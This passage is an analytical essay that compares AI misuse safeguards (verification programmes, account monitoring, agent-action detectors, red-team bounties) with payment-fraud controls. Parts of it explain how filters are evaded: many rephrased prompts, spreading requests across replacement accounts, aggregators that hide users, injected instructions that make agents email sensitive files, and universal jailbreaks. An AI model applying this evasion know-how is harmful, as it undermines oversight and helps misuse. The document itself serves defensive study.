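Fallback does not work for people whose jobs require the capability that the filter restricts. For example, companies hire people to break into their networks and find weaknesses before criminals do, and these testers need the same techniques that criminals use. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore verify the identity of some of these users and relax the filters for those they approve.

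Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels of access since October 2026.

| Level | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organizations and individuals | Analyzing malicious software, responding to break-ins, confirming that security flaws are real | Two days |
| Red Team | Organizations only, up to 75 users | Authorized break-in tests, developing attack tools | Two weeks, currently longer |
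| Specialized | Organizations only, up to 25 users | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques | None |

An individual needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work.

Red Team applicants must also show that they already do this kind of work. An established testing firm can cite a recognized accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic reviews Specialized applications together with the US government. Applicants who qualify only for a lower level receive it while they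 wait.

Approval changes only the cybersecurity filters, so an approved tester who asks about biological viruses is treated like everyone else. Some activities remain forbidden at every level, including extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic also warns that the filters may still block permitted work by approved users.

Anthropic normally requires approved users to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. By default, they can use their access only on their own organization's systems. A security firm needs separate approval to work for clients, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let a firm's customers write their own prompts. That restriction is sensible because Anthropic has verified the firm but not its customers.

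OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. According to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders on April 30, 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic's programme started. The newsletter's writer had a request to Claude blocked one morning and received approval from Anthropic that afternoon, but this was one person's experience in the first weeks of Anthropic's programme, before the present levels existed.

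For biology, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organizations its most capable models, with more permissive biology filters, for their own research and development. In *Expanding support for scientists* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that it was working with the US government to set up access for life science professionals and had enrolled the first participants. Vetted organizations can use its newest restricted model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, through the two verification programmes.

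OpenAI asks applicants for a verifiable identity and affiliation, and for a research purpose that fits their institution's mission, according to *Trusted access for biology research*. A cancer institute that wanted help making a virus more infectious would presumably have to explain why. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* limits one form of access to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, which also considers their biosafety and security controls. An independent biologist would not qualify, even with a good reason to ask.

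All of these programmes check a user once, before the risky requests arrive, whereas 3-D Secure checks a customer during a particular purchase. One approval can therefore cover thousands of requests, most of which the provider could not consider when it approved the user. An honest person who hasn't applied may also have to wait days to finish a task that the filter interrupted.

### Proof of identity does not prove intent

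A step-up check works well against card fraud because most card fraud is impersonation. The thief has the card number but not the cardholder's phone or fingerprint. If the bank confirms that the real cardholder is making the payment, the payment is probably not fraudulent. The check can still fail, for example when a thief tricks a customer into reading out a code.

The person misusing a language model usually owns the account, and knowing their name does not reveal what they will do with the answer. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial. He would probably have passed a check of his identity, employer and research purpose.

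Payments have a comparable problem in authorized scams, in which a criminal persuades the real customer to send the money. The criminal might pose as the bank's fraud department, a builder with new account details or a romantic partner. The customer passes every identity check because the customer is the one making the payment.

Strong authentication is less effective for bank transfers, where the EBA found its effect on fraud less clear than for cards. Losses from fraudulent transfers in the European Economic Area rose by 16 percent in 2024 to €2.2 billion. Customers bore about 85 percent of that, or nearly €1.9 billion, mainly because scammers tricked them into paying. These customer losses were about 45 percent of the €4.2 billion lost to fraud of all types.

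Banks check the payment as well as the customer's identity. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account and warn the customer if they differ. Some banks ask what the payment is for and show a warning about the type of scam that matches the answer. British banks can hold a suspicious transfer for up to 72 hours longer than usual while they investigate. Banks also score how unusual a transfer is, so a bank may phone a pensioner who is making a first large payment to a newly opened account, even though the pensioner logged in correctly.

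These measures work partly because the customer is a victim and wants to keep the money. A warning can help the customer recognise the scam, and a day's delay gives them time to ring a relative. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon already knows what the help is for, so a warning tells them nothing new, and they can wait a day. The scam therefore illustrates how identity checks fail, but it suggests few remedies for chatbot misuse. Asking about purpose and looking for unusual behaviour are the bank measures that transfer best, though a user planning misuse has a reason to lie.

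### Why verification may still help

Money laundering is closer to misuse than card fraud is, in that the criminal is often the bank's own customer and knows exactly what the payment is for. Banks can't observe the customer's intent, so they establish who the customer is and what business they are in, watch for payments that don't fit, and report suspicious ones to the authorities. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a similar three-level system for AI tools that design proteins or predict their structure. Research institutions would vouch for users, and monitoring would continue after approval.

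A check of this kind can reduce misuse without detecting intent if people who intend harm are less willing to take it. Suppose 100,000 people want help with a restricted task, and 100 of them intend harm. If 60 percent of the honest people get verified but only 5 percent of those who intend harm do, the approved group contains 59,940 honest users and five who intend harm. The harmful share falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 12,000, so the provider can relax the filter for that group. If both groups get verified at the same rate, the share stays at one in 1,000 and the check doesn't help.

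The first outcome is plausible for ordinary criminals. A person planning extortion has good reason not to give the provider a passport and a selfie and then let it record every request. Verification also makes it harder to return under a new name after a ban, and it gives investigators a lead.

Verification is less plausible as a deterrent to a government. An intelligence service can register a company, wait a year and hire two certified testers, or recruit someone who already works at an approved laboratory. The threat of being traced means little to an agency that its own state protects, and tracing an attacker after a biological attack doesn't help the people already infected. So verification probably deters least in the cases that justify the lowest thresholds.

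Approval also makes an account more valuable to steal, and the methods that protect card payments from theft work here too. A second proof of identity can keep out a criminal who impersonates a security firm to take over its account. Anthropic already requires Defense users to log in with more than one proof of identity. From December 15, 2026, that login must also resist phishing, in which a fake website captures the user's details. Also from that date, users can no longer rely on long-lived access keys, which work for anyone who copies them.

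Feldman and colleagues go further and argue that checking users should replace much of the checking of content. Their case is strongest for protein design, where nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do from its sequence, so a filter may have nothing recognizable to flag. A conversation with a chatbot usually contains more evidence. If a verified security tester asks how to break into a client's network and then how to demand a ransom from it, the second question suggests a criminal purpose that a passport check could not have revealed.

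## Scoring one event, an account or a network

The security tester's two questions are more suspicious together than apart. Breaking into a client's network is the tester's job, and someone writing a training course might ask about ransom demands. A team building a filter therefore has to choose whether it judges one request, a conversation, everything an account has done, or many accounts at once. Fraud teams made this choice long ago, and their systems rarely judge a payment by itself.

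### What one payment leaves out

A payment record contains little more than an amount, a time, a shop and a card number. If someone spends $49 at an online pet shop, the record doesn't show whether the buyer is a dog owner or a thief. Fraud systems therefore compare the payment with the card's running profile. They also measure velocity, the number of payments in a short time.

The payments below are invented. They come from one card whose owner makes about 200 purchases a year, at an average of $45.

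| Time | Shop | Amount | Amount ÷ average | Payments in last 30 minutes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 14:02 | Pharmacy | $38 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 14:07 | Bookshop | $52 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 14:11 | Toy shop | $41 | 0.9 | 3 |
| 14:16 | Pet shop | $49 | 1.1 | 4 |
| 14:20 | Cosmetics | $44 | 1.0 | 5 |

All five amounts are close to the average, so a system that checked only amounts would approve every payment. But the owner normally makes about four purchases a week, and these five came within 18 minutes. If the bank asks for a one-time code at the fourth payment, it protects $93 of the $224. If it asks at the third, it protects $134 but interrupts more people who are just buying Christmas presents.

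Velocity checks on a card can't catch a thief who has five stolen cards from five banks and makes one purchase with each. Each card shows a single payment of normal size, so no issuer has a reason to decline it. The five payments may still share a phone or a delivery address. Link analysis looks for these connections by treating cards, devices, addresses and shops as points and joining any two that appear in the same payment. If the thief used one phone for all five purchases, all five cards are joined to that phone.

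A shop can find this link if all five orders arrive there. If the thief uses five shops as well, only a company that handles payments for many shops and banks can find it. Card networks sell services based on this wider view. Mastercard, for example, advertises that *Decision Intelligence Pro* bases its score on relationships among cardholders and retailers. This can help even when a customer buys from a shop for the first time, because the purchase is presumably less risky if many similar customers already buy there without trouble.

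Visa's score, which thousands of banks use, also covers payments on other networks' cards. According to a Visa sales document, one of those banks, Emirates NBD, estimated that it prevented $45 million of fraud on its non-Visa cards between September 2022 and May 2024. It makes sense for a bank to want one score for all its cards, since a thief may hold several kinds.

Fraud teams can also keep profiles of things other than cards. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features*, describe a system at Microsoft that tracks the fraud rate of each entity in a payment, which might be a product or a type of device:

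fraud rate = fraudulent payments in the period ÷ all payments in the period

The system calculates this fraud rate over a long period and a short one. Suppose a games console had 40 frauds in 20,000 sales over three months, or 0.2 percent, but 30 in 1,500 over the past week, or 2 percent. The long period gives a reliable normal rate, and the short one shows that thieves have started buying consoles. The next console order then looks riskier even if the card's history is clean. Recent rates are always too low because cardholders take weeks to report some frauds, but in Microsoft's data the recent rates still rose and fell with the final ones.

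### From a message to a group of accounts

A language model provider has a similar choice of units.

| Unit | Closest unit in payments | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Message | One payment | An openly harmful request |
| Exchange | One payment | A harmful answer to an innocent-looking question |
| Conversation | A shopping trip | Steps that lead towards harm |
| Account | A card and its history | Repeated attempts, or a task split between conversations |
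| Group of accounts | Cards linked by a device | A campaign too large for one account |

Anthropic's newer classifiers, which evaluate the question and answer together, cover the first two rows and can cover much of the third. They miss a plan split across conversations. A person who wants to defraud pensioners might ask for a sample bank letter on Monday, a list of banks popular with older people on Wednesday and a web form on Friday. Each request has an ordinary use, so a filter would be right to give each one a low score.

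Repetition is another pattern that no single exchange shows. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Suppose a filter blocks 99 percent of harmful requests, and each variation has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

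1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95 percent

The real figure is probably lower, because a filter that blocks one version tends to block similar ones. But the attacker also triggers nearly 300 blocks. If the provider counts blocks by account and suspends the account after ten, the chance of success falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent, even though the filter is no more accurate.

An account's history can also protect honest users. Anthropic says it is working to reduce false positives partly by considering "account trust signals", without listing them. The effect of such a signal is easiest to calculate with odds:

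odds of harm after the request = odds before it × how many times more often harmful users send such a request

Suppose harmful users send a certain kind of request 50 times as often as honest ones do. If one in 1,000 new accounts is harmful, the odds that a new account sending this request is harmful are about 50 to 1,000, a probability of about 5 percent. If only one in 100,000 long-established accounts is harmful, the probability for one of those is about 0.05 percent. With a threshold of 1 percent, the provider would block the new user and answer the established one, even if they sent identical requests.

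An account's history is most useful when someone steals the account. In a case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), criminals stole a company's API key, a code that lets programs use the model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. As with a stolen card, the provider can compare the thief's behaviour with the owner's earlier use. If an attacker opens the account, it has no legitimate history, so the provider has to rely on the content of the requests, how quickly they arrive and their links to other accounts.

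### A fraud detector for AI agents

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns*, applied fraud detection methods to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and a web browser. Their detector runs after the agent has chosen an action but before it acts, much as a card payment is authorized before it is settled. Two thresholds determine whether the system allows, restricts or blocks the action. Restricting it could mean asking the user to confirm.

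The team found no public set of labelled agent sessions, so it generated 12,000 sessions from templates. In a typical attack, the agent reads a sensitive file and then emails it to an outsider. Some attacks begin with harmless web pages, some move gradually from low-risk tools to high-risk ones, and some read several files before sending anything. The bad instructions can come from the user or from text that someone else planted in a document.

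The detector summarizes the session so far in 42 numbers, or features. Eleven of them imitate fraud signals, such as the total risk of the tools used so far, the share of the last three actions that used a high-risk tool, and whether the recipient of an email is new. An XGBoost model, the kind Stripe once used alongside its neural network, turns the features into a risk score.

The test contained 1,200 attacks and 1,200 legitimate sessions. Each detector rescored each session after every turn, which gave about 6,000 partial sessions. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of partial attack sessions that raise an alarm.

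| Detector | Precision | Recall | Attacks stopped | Time per check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keyword rules | 100% | 25% | 68% | 0.4 ms |
| Language model, latest turn only | 100% | 15% | 15% | 43 ms |
| Language model, last three turns | 99% | 55% | 77% | 43 ms |
| Fraud-style detector | 90% | 66% | 92% | 4.6 ms |

The fraud-style detector could stop 92 percent of attacks with a recall of only 66 percent because one alarm in time is enough to stop an attack. Recall may also be low because the team labelled every partial attack session as harmful from the first turn, when there may be nothing suspicious to find.

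Most of the improvement came from looking at more of the session. With the same language model, reading three turns instead of one raised the share of attacks stopped from 15 to 77 percent. The fraud-style detector added another 15 points and was much faster, but the difference in speed is small compared with the time an agent takes to plan its next step. Yu and colleagues put 4.6 milliseconds at 0.6 percent of that time, which implies about 770 milliseconds of planning, so the slower check would add about 6 percent. A probe that reused the agent's own computation might avoid most of that delay.

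The keyword rules stopped 68 percent of attacks with no false alarms in the reported figures, largely by spotting the names of sensitive files. That result is a reason for caution about the data, because file names are unlikely to separate attacks from ordinary work so cleanly in a real office.

A more serious problem is that the best features closely match the attacks. In a separate comparison, the eleven fraud features alone stopped 87 percent of attacks, and removing them from the full set cut the figure from 94 to 76 percent. But one of these features measures bursts of risky actions, and one of the attack templates is a burst of risky actions. Another counts the turns between reading a sensitive file and sending something outside, which is almost the team's definition of an attack. The experiment shows that a small, fast model can find patterns its designers already know, but it provides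 little evidence about attacks they did not think of.

Attacks were also far more common in the test than they would be in ordinary use. A precision of 90 percent means one false alarm for every nine correct ones. If half of the partial sessions came from attacks, the detector flagged 66 of every 100 harmful ones and 66 ÷ 9 = 7.3 of every 100 legitimate ones. Now suppose that only one session in 1,000 is an attack, that attacks and legitimate sessions are equally long, and that both rates stay the same. Among 100,000 partial sessions, the detector would raise 66 correct alarms and about 7,300 false ones:

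66 ÷ (66 + 7,300) = about 1 percent

The system's false positive rate would have to fall from 7.3 percent to less than 0.07 percent for half of its alarms to be correct. Raising the threshold would lower the rate, but the system would also catch fewer attacks. At the current rate, it would interrupt about one legitimate step in 14, even if it only asked users to confirm.

### Records that providers may not keep

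A card issuer has to keep payment records to send bills and handle disputes. A language model provider can usually answer a request without earlier conversations, which may contain medical notes, legal advice or unreleased software. Many businesses therefore insist on zero data retention, under which the provider keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company's existing checks for these customers evaluate each interaction individually, so they cannot detect a pattern across several.

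Anthropic restricted this option when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days for Fable 5, its successors 5.1 and 5.2, and the restricted Mythos models. The rule did not affect ordinary consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Staff cannot read the retained text by default. According to Anthropic, a small group of approved reviewers can read it in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

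Business customers objected to the data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, also declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the secret questions.

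Less than three months after the launch, Anthropic offered a compromise. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of these records for serious misuse and stolen credentials, and sends any warnings to the customer. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. Real-time filters still check their requests, but Anthropic no longer has a stored history of them.

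OpenAI announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. According to OpenAI's documentation, customers who combine it with zero retention must provide their own storage. The main difference is that OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert, without the text, and can act on it.

If a thief is using a bank's API key, warning the bank is enough, because the bank wants to stop the thief. But if the customer is a front company set up for misuse, a warning sent only to the customer reveals to the attacker what was detected, so the provider needs at least a limited signal of its own. Storing each customer's data separately probably also makes it harder to compare activity across customers, which link analysis requires.

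A provider could store only the number of blocked requests and a running risk score for each account instead of the full text, much as the card profile earlier consisted of a count and a total. This would catch the attacker who tries 300 variations but not the person planning to defraud pensioners, whose requests all had low scores. The provider also could not search old conversations after discovering a new kind of attack. Keeping the full text for thirty days allows such a search, but someone who asks one question a week leaves only four or five in that window.

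### Accounts that are cheap to replace

Suspending an account after ten blocks works only if the attacker cannot easily open another. With 30 accounts, the attacker in the earlier example again has 300 attempts and a 95 percent chance of success. A card thief can also switch cards, but has to steal or buy each one, and a bank checks a customer's identity before issuing a card. A chatbot account may require little more than an email address and a way to pay.

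The best-documented campaigns across many accounts are competitors' attempts to distill Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. One typical prompt, which any business might send, told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

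In later campaigns, how busy each account looked depended on how many accounts shared the traffic. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that Anthropic blamed operators linked to Alibaba for 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, 2026. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy office worker might equal. WDEZ reports a later Anthropic estimate of 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. If about 3,500 accounts produced that peak, each averaged about 860 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock.

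A simple velocity limit on each account would catch the second pattern but not the first. Links between accounts can reveal both. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing. Fraud teams use the same clues to connect five stolen cards to one phone.

Links also produce false positives. Students at one university may share an internet address, and colleagues may share a company card. Resellers make this worse by running large pools of accounts for many clients. One such network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Closing the pool would stop the distillation campaign but also cut off customers who only wanted access to Claude.

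A new account has no profile, but its activity in the first few days can still suggest misuse. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance and for subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest. A legitimate company moving its work to a new provider might look similar, so these signals are better reasons to investigate an account than to close it.

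In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data collected by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. If distillers would otherwise collect 3 million exchanges in a day, a 90 percent cut would leave them with 300,000 and a 99 percent cut with 30,000. The true reduction may be smaller, because a provider can count only the distillation it recognizes.

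Methods that work against distillation may not work against more dangerous misuse. A company training a model needs an enormous number of answers, and that volume helps the provider detect it. Someone who wants help with a weapon may need only a dozen answers over several weeks, too few for velocity to be useful. The provider then has to connect the requests by their subject, and it needs the text to do that.

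### What AI companies share

If Anthropic closes an account, its owner can take the same request to OpenAI or Google. No company can see requests across AI providers the way a card network sees payments across banks. The three American agencies say that Chinese companies distilling models spread their requests over several providers and platforms so that no single one can detect the whole campaign. Some requests pass through aggregators, services that offer many companies' models in one place and automatically obscure information about the user. A shop's bank cannot hide the card from the issuer in this way, because the issuer needs to know which card to charge.

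AI companies exchange some information, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a US congressional subcommittee that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as suspected attackers, and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and safety methods. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of leading models.

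Companies seem to share more about distillation. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It also says that industry partners who had seen the same actors helped it identify some of the companies responsible. A blog post titled *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they were sharing detection methods through the Forum.

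This is still very different from a card network. Visa receives each payment as it happens, in a standard format and with a card number that stays the same from shop to shop. AI companies mostly exchange what they have learned from past attacks, and a user can give each company a different email address. A shared list of jailbreaks can improve every member's filter, but companies cannot use it to tell that someone OpenAI suspended in the morning opened a Claude account that afternoon.

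Cloud companies are better placed to make that connection. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude alongside other developers' models, so they could compare one customer's use of several models. They would still miss anyone who bought access directly from each developer.

AI companies could also compare the payment cards used for accounts they have closed for serious misuse, scrambling the card numbers so that no company had to reveal its customer list. An attacker would then need a new card as well as a new email address to start again. But sharing this information would also spread mistakes, so an honest researcher wrongly suspended by one company could lose access to every leading model on the same day.

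## How a miss is discovered and who pays for it

An AI company can close an account or warn a competitor only after it discovers the misuse. Banks have an easier task because cardholders discover much of the fraud.

Suppose a thief used a stolen card number to buy the $80 shoes. The real cardholder sees the charge on a statement and disputes it. The issuer refunds the $80 and usually recovers it from the acquirer, which takes it from the shop. This chargeback makes a particular company bear the loss, and it also gives the fraud team a label marking the payment as probably fraudulent. Stripe builds its fraud model on these labels to predict whether the cardholder's bank will charge a payment back for fraud, according to *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk by Manapat, one of its managers.

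### Late and mistaken labels

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) measured the time between the first fraud on a card and the moment the bank blocked it. Banks blocked 1 percent of compromised cards within an hour, 30 percent within a day, and most within a week to ten days. More than 90 percent of the cards had at least one further payment within a day of the first fraud, and about 70 percent had at least three, although the cardholders presumably made some of these payments themselves.

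A chargeback can take longer than a block because some cardholders notice fraud only weeks later. Stripe therefore waits 60 days before it treats an undisputed payment as honest. In Manapat's example, a team that trains a model on December 31 uses payments from January to September and tests it on October's, so the data contain no examples of a type of fraud that first appeared in November.

Investigators can get some labels sooner by phoning cardholders. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that sends investigators 100 alerts a day. It trains one model on old payments with settled labels and another on the investigators' recent answers, then takes a weighted average of the two scores.

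Some disputes are also mistaken or dishonest. Some customers forget a purchase, and others keep the goods and falsely claim that a thief bought them. Suppose 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and cardholders report 90 of these but also dispute 30 legitimate purchases. The fraud team then receives 120 fraud labels, a quarter of them wrong, and labels the ten unreported frauds as legitimate. A model trained on this data learns to flag some ordinary customers.

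Visa lets a shop answer a false dispute with evidence that the same customer bought from it before without complaint. If a fraud report qualifies under this rule, called Compelling Evidence 3.0, and the evidence arrives before Visa extracts the data, Visa leaves the report out of its count of the shop's frauds (Visa, 2025).

### Declined payments have no label

When a bank declines a payment, there is no charge to dispute, so the bank never learns whether it stopped a thief or an honest customer.

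This gap can damage the next model. Manapat describes a team that retrained its model after a year with the same features, algorithm and amount of data. The new model performed much worse, mainly because the old one had blocked most of the obvious fraud and so removed it from the training data. If the old model blocked most payments where the buyer's country differed from the card's, the few that remained would be the ones that looked safest. The new model might then score payments from foreign buyers as low risk.

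A team could label every blocked payment as fraud, which *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes as common practice. But this also labels wrongly blocked legitimate payments as fraud, so the next model learns to repeat the mistake.

The remedy is to approve a small random share of the payments that the system would have blocked. Manapat gives an invented example with a million payments and a blocking threshold of 50 on a scale up to 100. The system approves 5 percent of the payments above the threshold, so each approved payment represents 20 payments that scored above it.

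| Score | Payments | Outcomes known | Frauds seen | Each counts as | Estimated frauds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

The model therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89 percent. About 80,000 of the 100,000 payments it flags are fraudulent, a precision of 80 percent. Without the weights, the team would count 4,000 caught frauds out of 14,000 and conclude that the model caught only 29 percent. The team also uses the weights in training, so that obvious fraud appears in its true proportion in the next model's training data. The team can also use the sample to estimate the effect of raising the threshold to 62, without trying it on customers.

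Getting these labels by letting 4,000 frauds through costs $320,000 if each fraud costs $80. Manapat recommends spending the money where the model is least certain. In his illustration, a payment that scores 55 has a 30 percent chance of approval and, if approved, counts as 3.3 payments, while one that scores 65 has a 20 percent chance and counts as five. At a score of 100, the system might approve one payment in 1,000. A risk team could set a monthly budget for these losses, such as $10,000, which would cover 125 frauds at $80 each.

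Approving fewer payments makes the estimates less certain. The margin of error on the 80 percent precision is about one percentage point with 5,000 approved payments, but about 11 points with 50. Large weights cause a similar problem at the highest fraud scores, where one honest payment counts as 1,000 false declines.

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) also favours approving doubtful payments when the expected cost is low or the model is uncertain. Insurers face the same difficulty when they investigate only the most suspicious claims. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends choosing claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its estimated probability of fraud. A claim with a 60 percent probability would then be twice as likely to be investigated as one with a 30 percent probability.

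Checking payments entirely at random would waste most of investigators' effort. In Carcillo and colleagues' data, about 0.2 percent of payments were fraudulent, so investigators who checked 100 random payments a day would find about one fraud every five days.

eBay has tried to learn from blocked payments without approving any. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained a fraud model on 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked ones without. For the blocked payments, a language model wrote the rule that rewarded or penalized the fraud model during training. This rule relied mainly on eBay's newest risk score and on what type of buyer was paying.

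The researchers set each model's threshold to catch 80 percent of the fraud by value. With the new model, 55 percent of the money blocked was fraudulent, compared with 50 percent for a model trained only on approved payments and 47 percent for eBay's production score. The advantage was less consistent at 90 percent recall, where the model trained on approved payments did better in three of the four months. A bigger limitation is that the test needs payments with known outcomes, so it can't show whether the rule labeled the blocked payments correctly. The rule fills in those missing labels with another model's predictions. Randomly approving some payments that would otherwise be blocked costs more but produces real outcomes.

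### Satisfied attackers do not complain

Language model filters lack most of this feedback loop. In payments, the victim of a miss sees a strange charge and wants a refund, while an honest customer whose card is declined may just leave the shop. With a chatbot, a user who is wrongly refused may complain, but a user who gets help with a crime has no reason to report it.

The victim rarely knows which company to complain to. A pensioner who receives a convincing letter from a fake bank can report it to the police, but can't tell whether a language model wrote it, let alone which one. Even if the police find the person behind the letter, the model's provider may no longer have the conversation that produced it.

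A team that relied on user reports would hear almost entirely about false positives. It would keep getting new evidence for loosening the filter and almost none for tightening it. Complaints about misses could stay at zero while misses rose.

A language model provider can learn more from a blocked request than a bank can from a blocked payment. The payment doesn't show whether the buyer was a thief, but a reviewer who reads the request can often tell whether it asks for something forbidden. The reviewer can also read requests that the filter allowed, although the misses among them are hard to find.

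Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the filter catches 90 percent of them, so that it misses one harmful request in every 100,000 requests. Reviewers would have to read about a million randomly chosen requests to find ten misses. At a minute each, that would take about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for eight people.

Reviewers can save time by reading more of the requests that scored just below the threshold. If half of the ten misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring allowed requests, reviewers can find those five in about 170 hours. They can then read a random 10,000 of the other 990,000 and count each one as 99, as Stripe does with its approved payments. But they would probably find no misses in this second sample. The provider would learn a lot about requests that scored near the threshold but very little about harmful ones that scored far below it.

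Reading also can't reveal intent, and customers with zero data retention leave nothing to read. But reading avoids the main drawback of random approval, because nobody has to receive a harmful answer.

### Trial runs on live traffic

A provider can also run a new filter on real requests without letting it block anything. Cunningham and colleagues did this with Anthropic's probe-based filter on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. The 0.05 percent refusal rate in the earlier comparison of cascades comes from that test.

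A trial run in which the filter blocks nothing can show how many people it would interrupt. Reviewers can also read the whole of an answer the filter would have stopped and decide whether stopping it would have been right. For payments, Stripe recommends a more limited test, in which a shop applies a new threshold to a sample of transactions before using it on all of them.

A low refusal rate in a trial run doesn't show how many harmful exchanges the filter missed, since a filter that never flagged anything would have a refusal rate of zero. To estimate misses, a team needs exchanges it already knows are harmful, and the most realistic ones come from people trying to get past the filter.

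### Paid attackers

Red-teamers attack a system with its owner's permission. Paying them to report when they get past the filter solves the problem of misses going unreported.

In Anthropic's first large test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to nearly all of ten questions about weapons. From usage logs, they estimated that participants spent about 4,700 hours trying (plausible range 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and nobody got fully detailed answers to more than six. But the prototype refused far too many ordinary requests for public use, and the filters Anthropic later deployed were not necessarily as strong.

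Cunningham and colleagues used similar tests to compare four later systems. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of eight questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The last column gives a 95 percent range for the true rate, calculated from the number of vulnerabilities and assuming they occur independently.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% range |
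|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10–32 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–21 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate depends on a single event. To find the top of its range, suppose that the system is weak enough for red-teamers to find an average of λ vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. The chance that they find one or none is

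e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

The highest plausible rate is about 28 vulnerabilities per million queries, or 5.57 per 198,000. At that rate, the chance of finding at most one in 198,000 queries is 2.5 percent. The lowest plausible rate is about 0.13 per million, at which the chance of finding at least one is also 2.5 percent. The highest rate is more than 200 times the lowest.

The oldest and newest systems together had 14 vulnerabilities in 893,000 queries. The newest received 22 percent of the queries and had only one of the vulnerabilities, so one more discovery would have doubled its rate. If both systems were equally easy to break, the newest would have about three of the 14 on average, but it would have one or none about 15 percent of the time. The result favours the newest system but does not establish that it is stronger.

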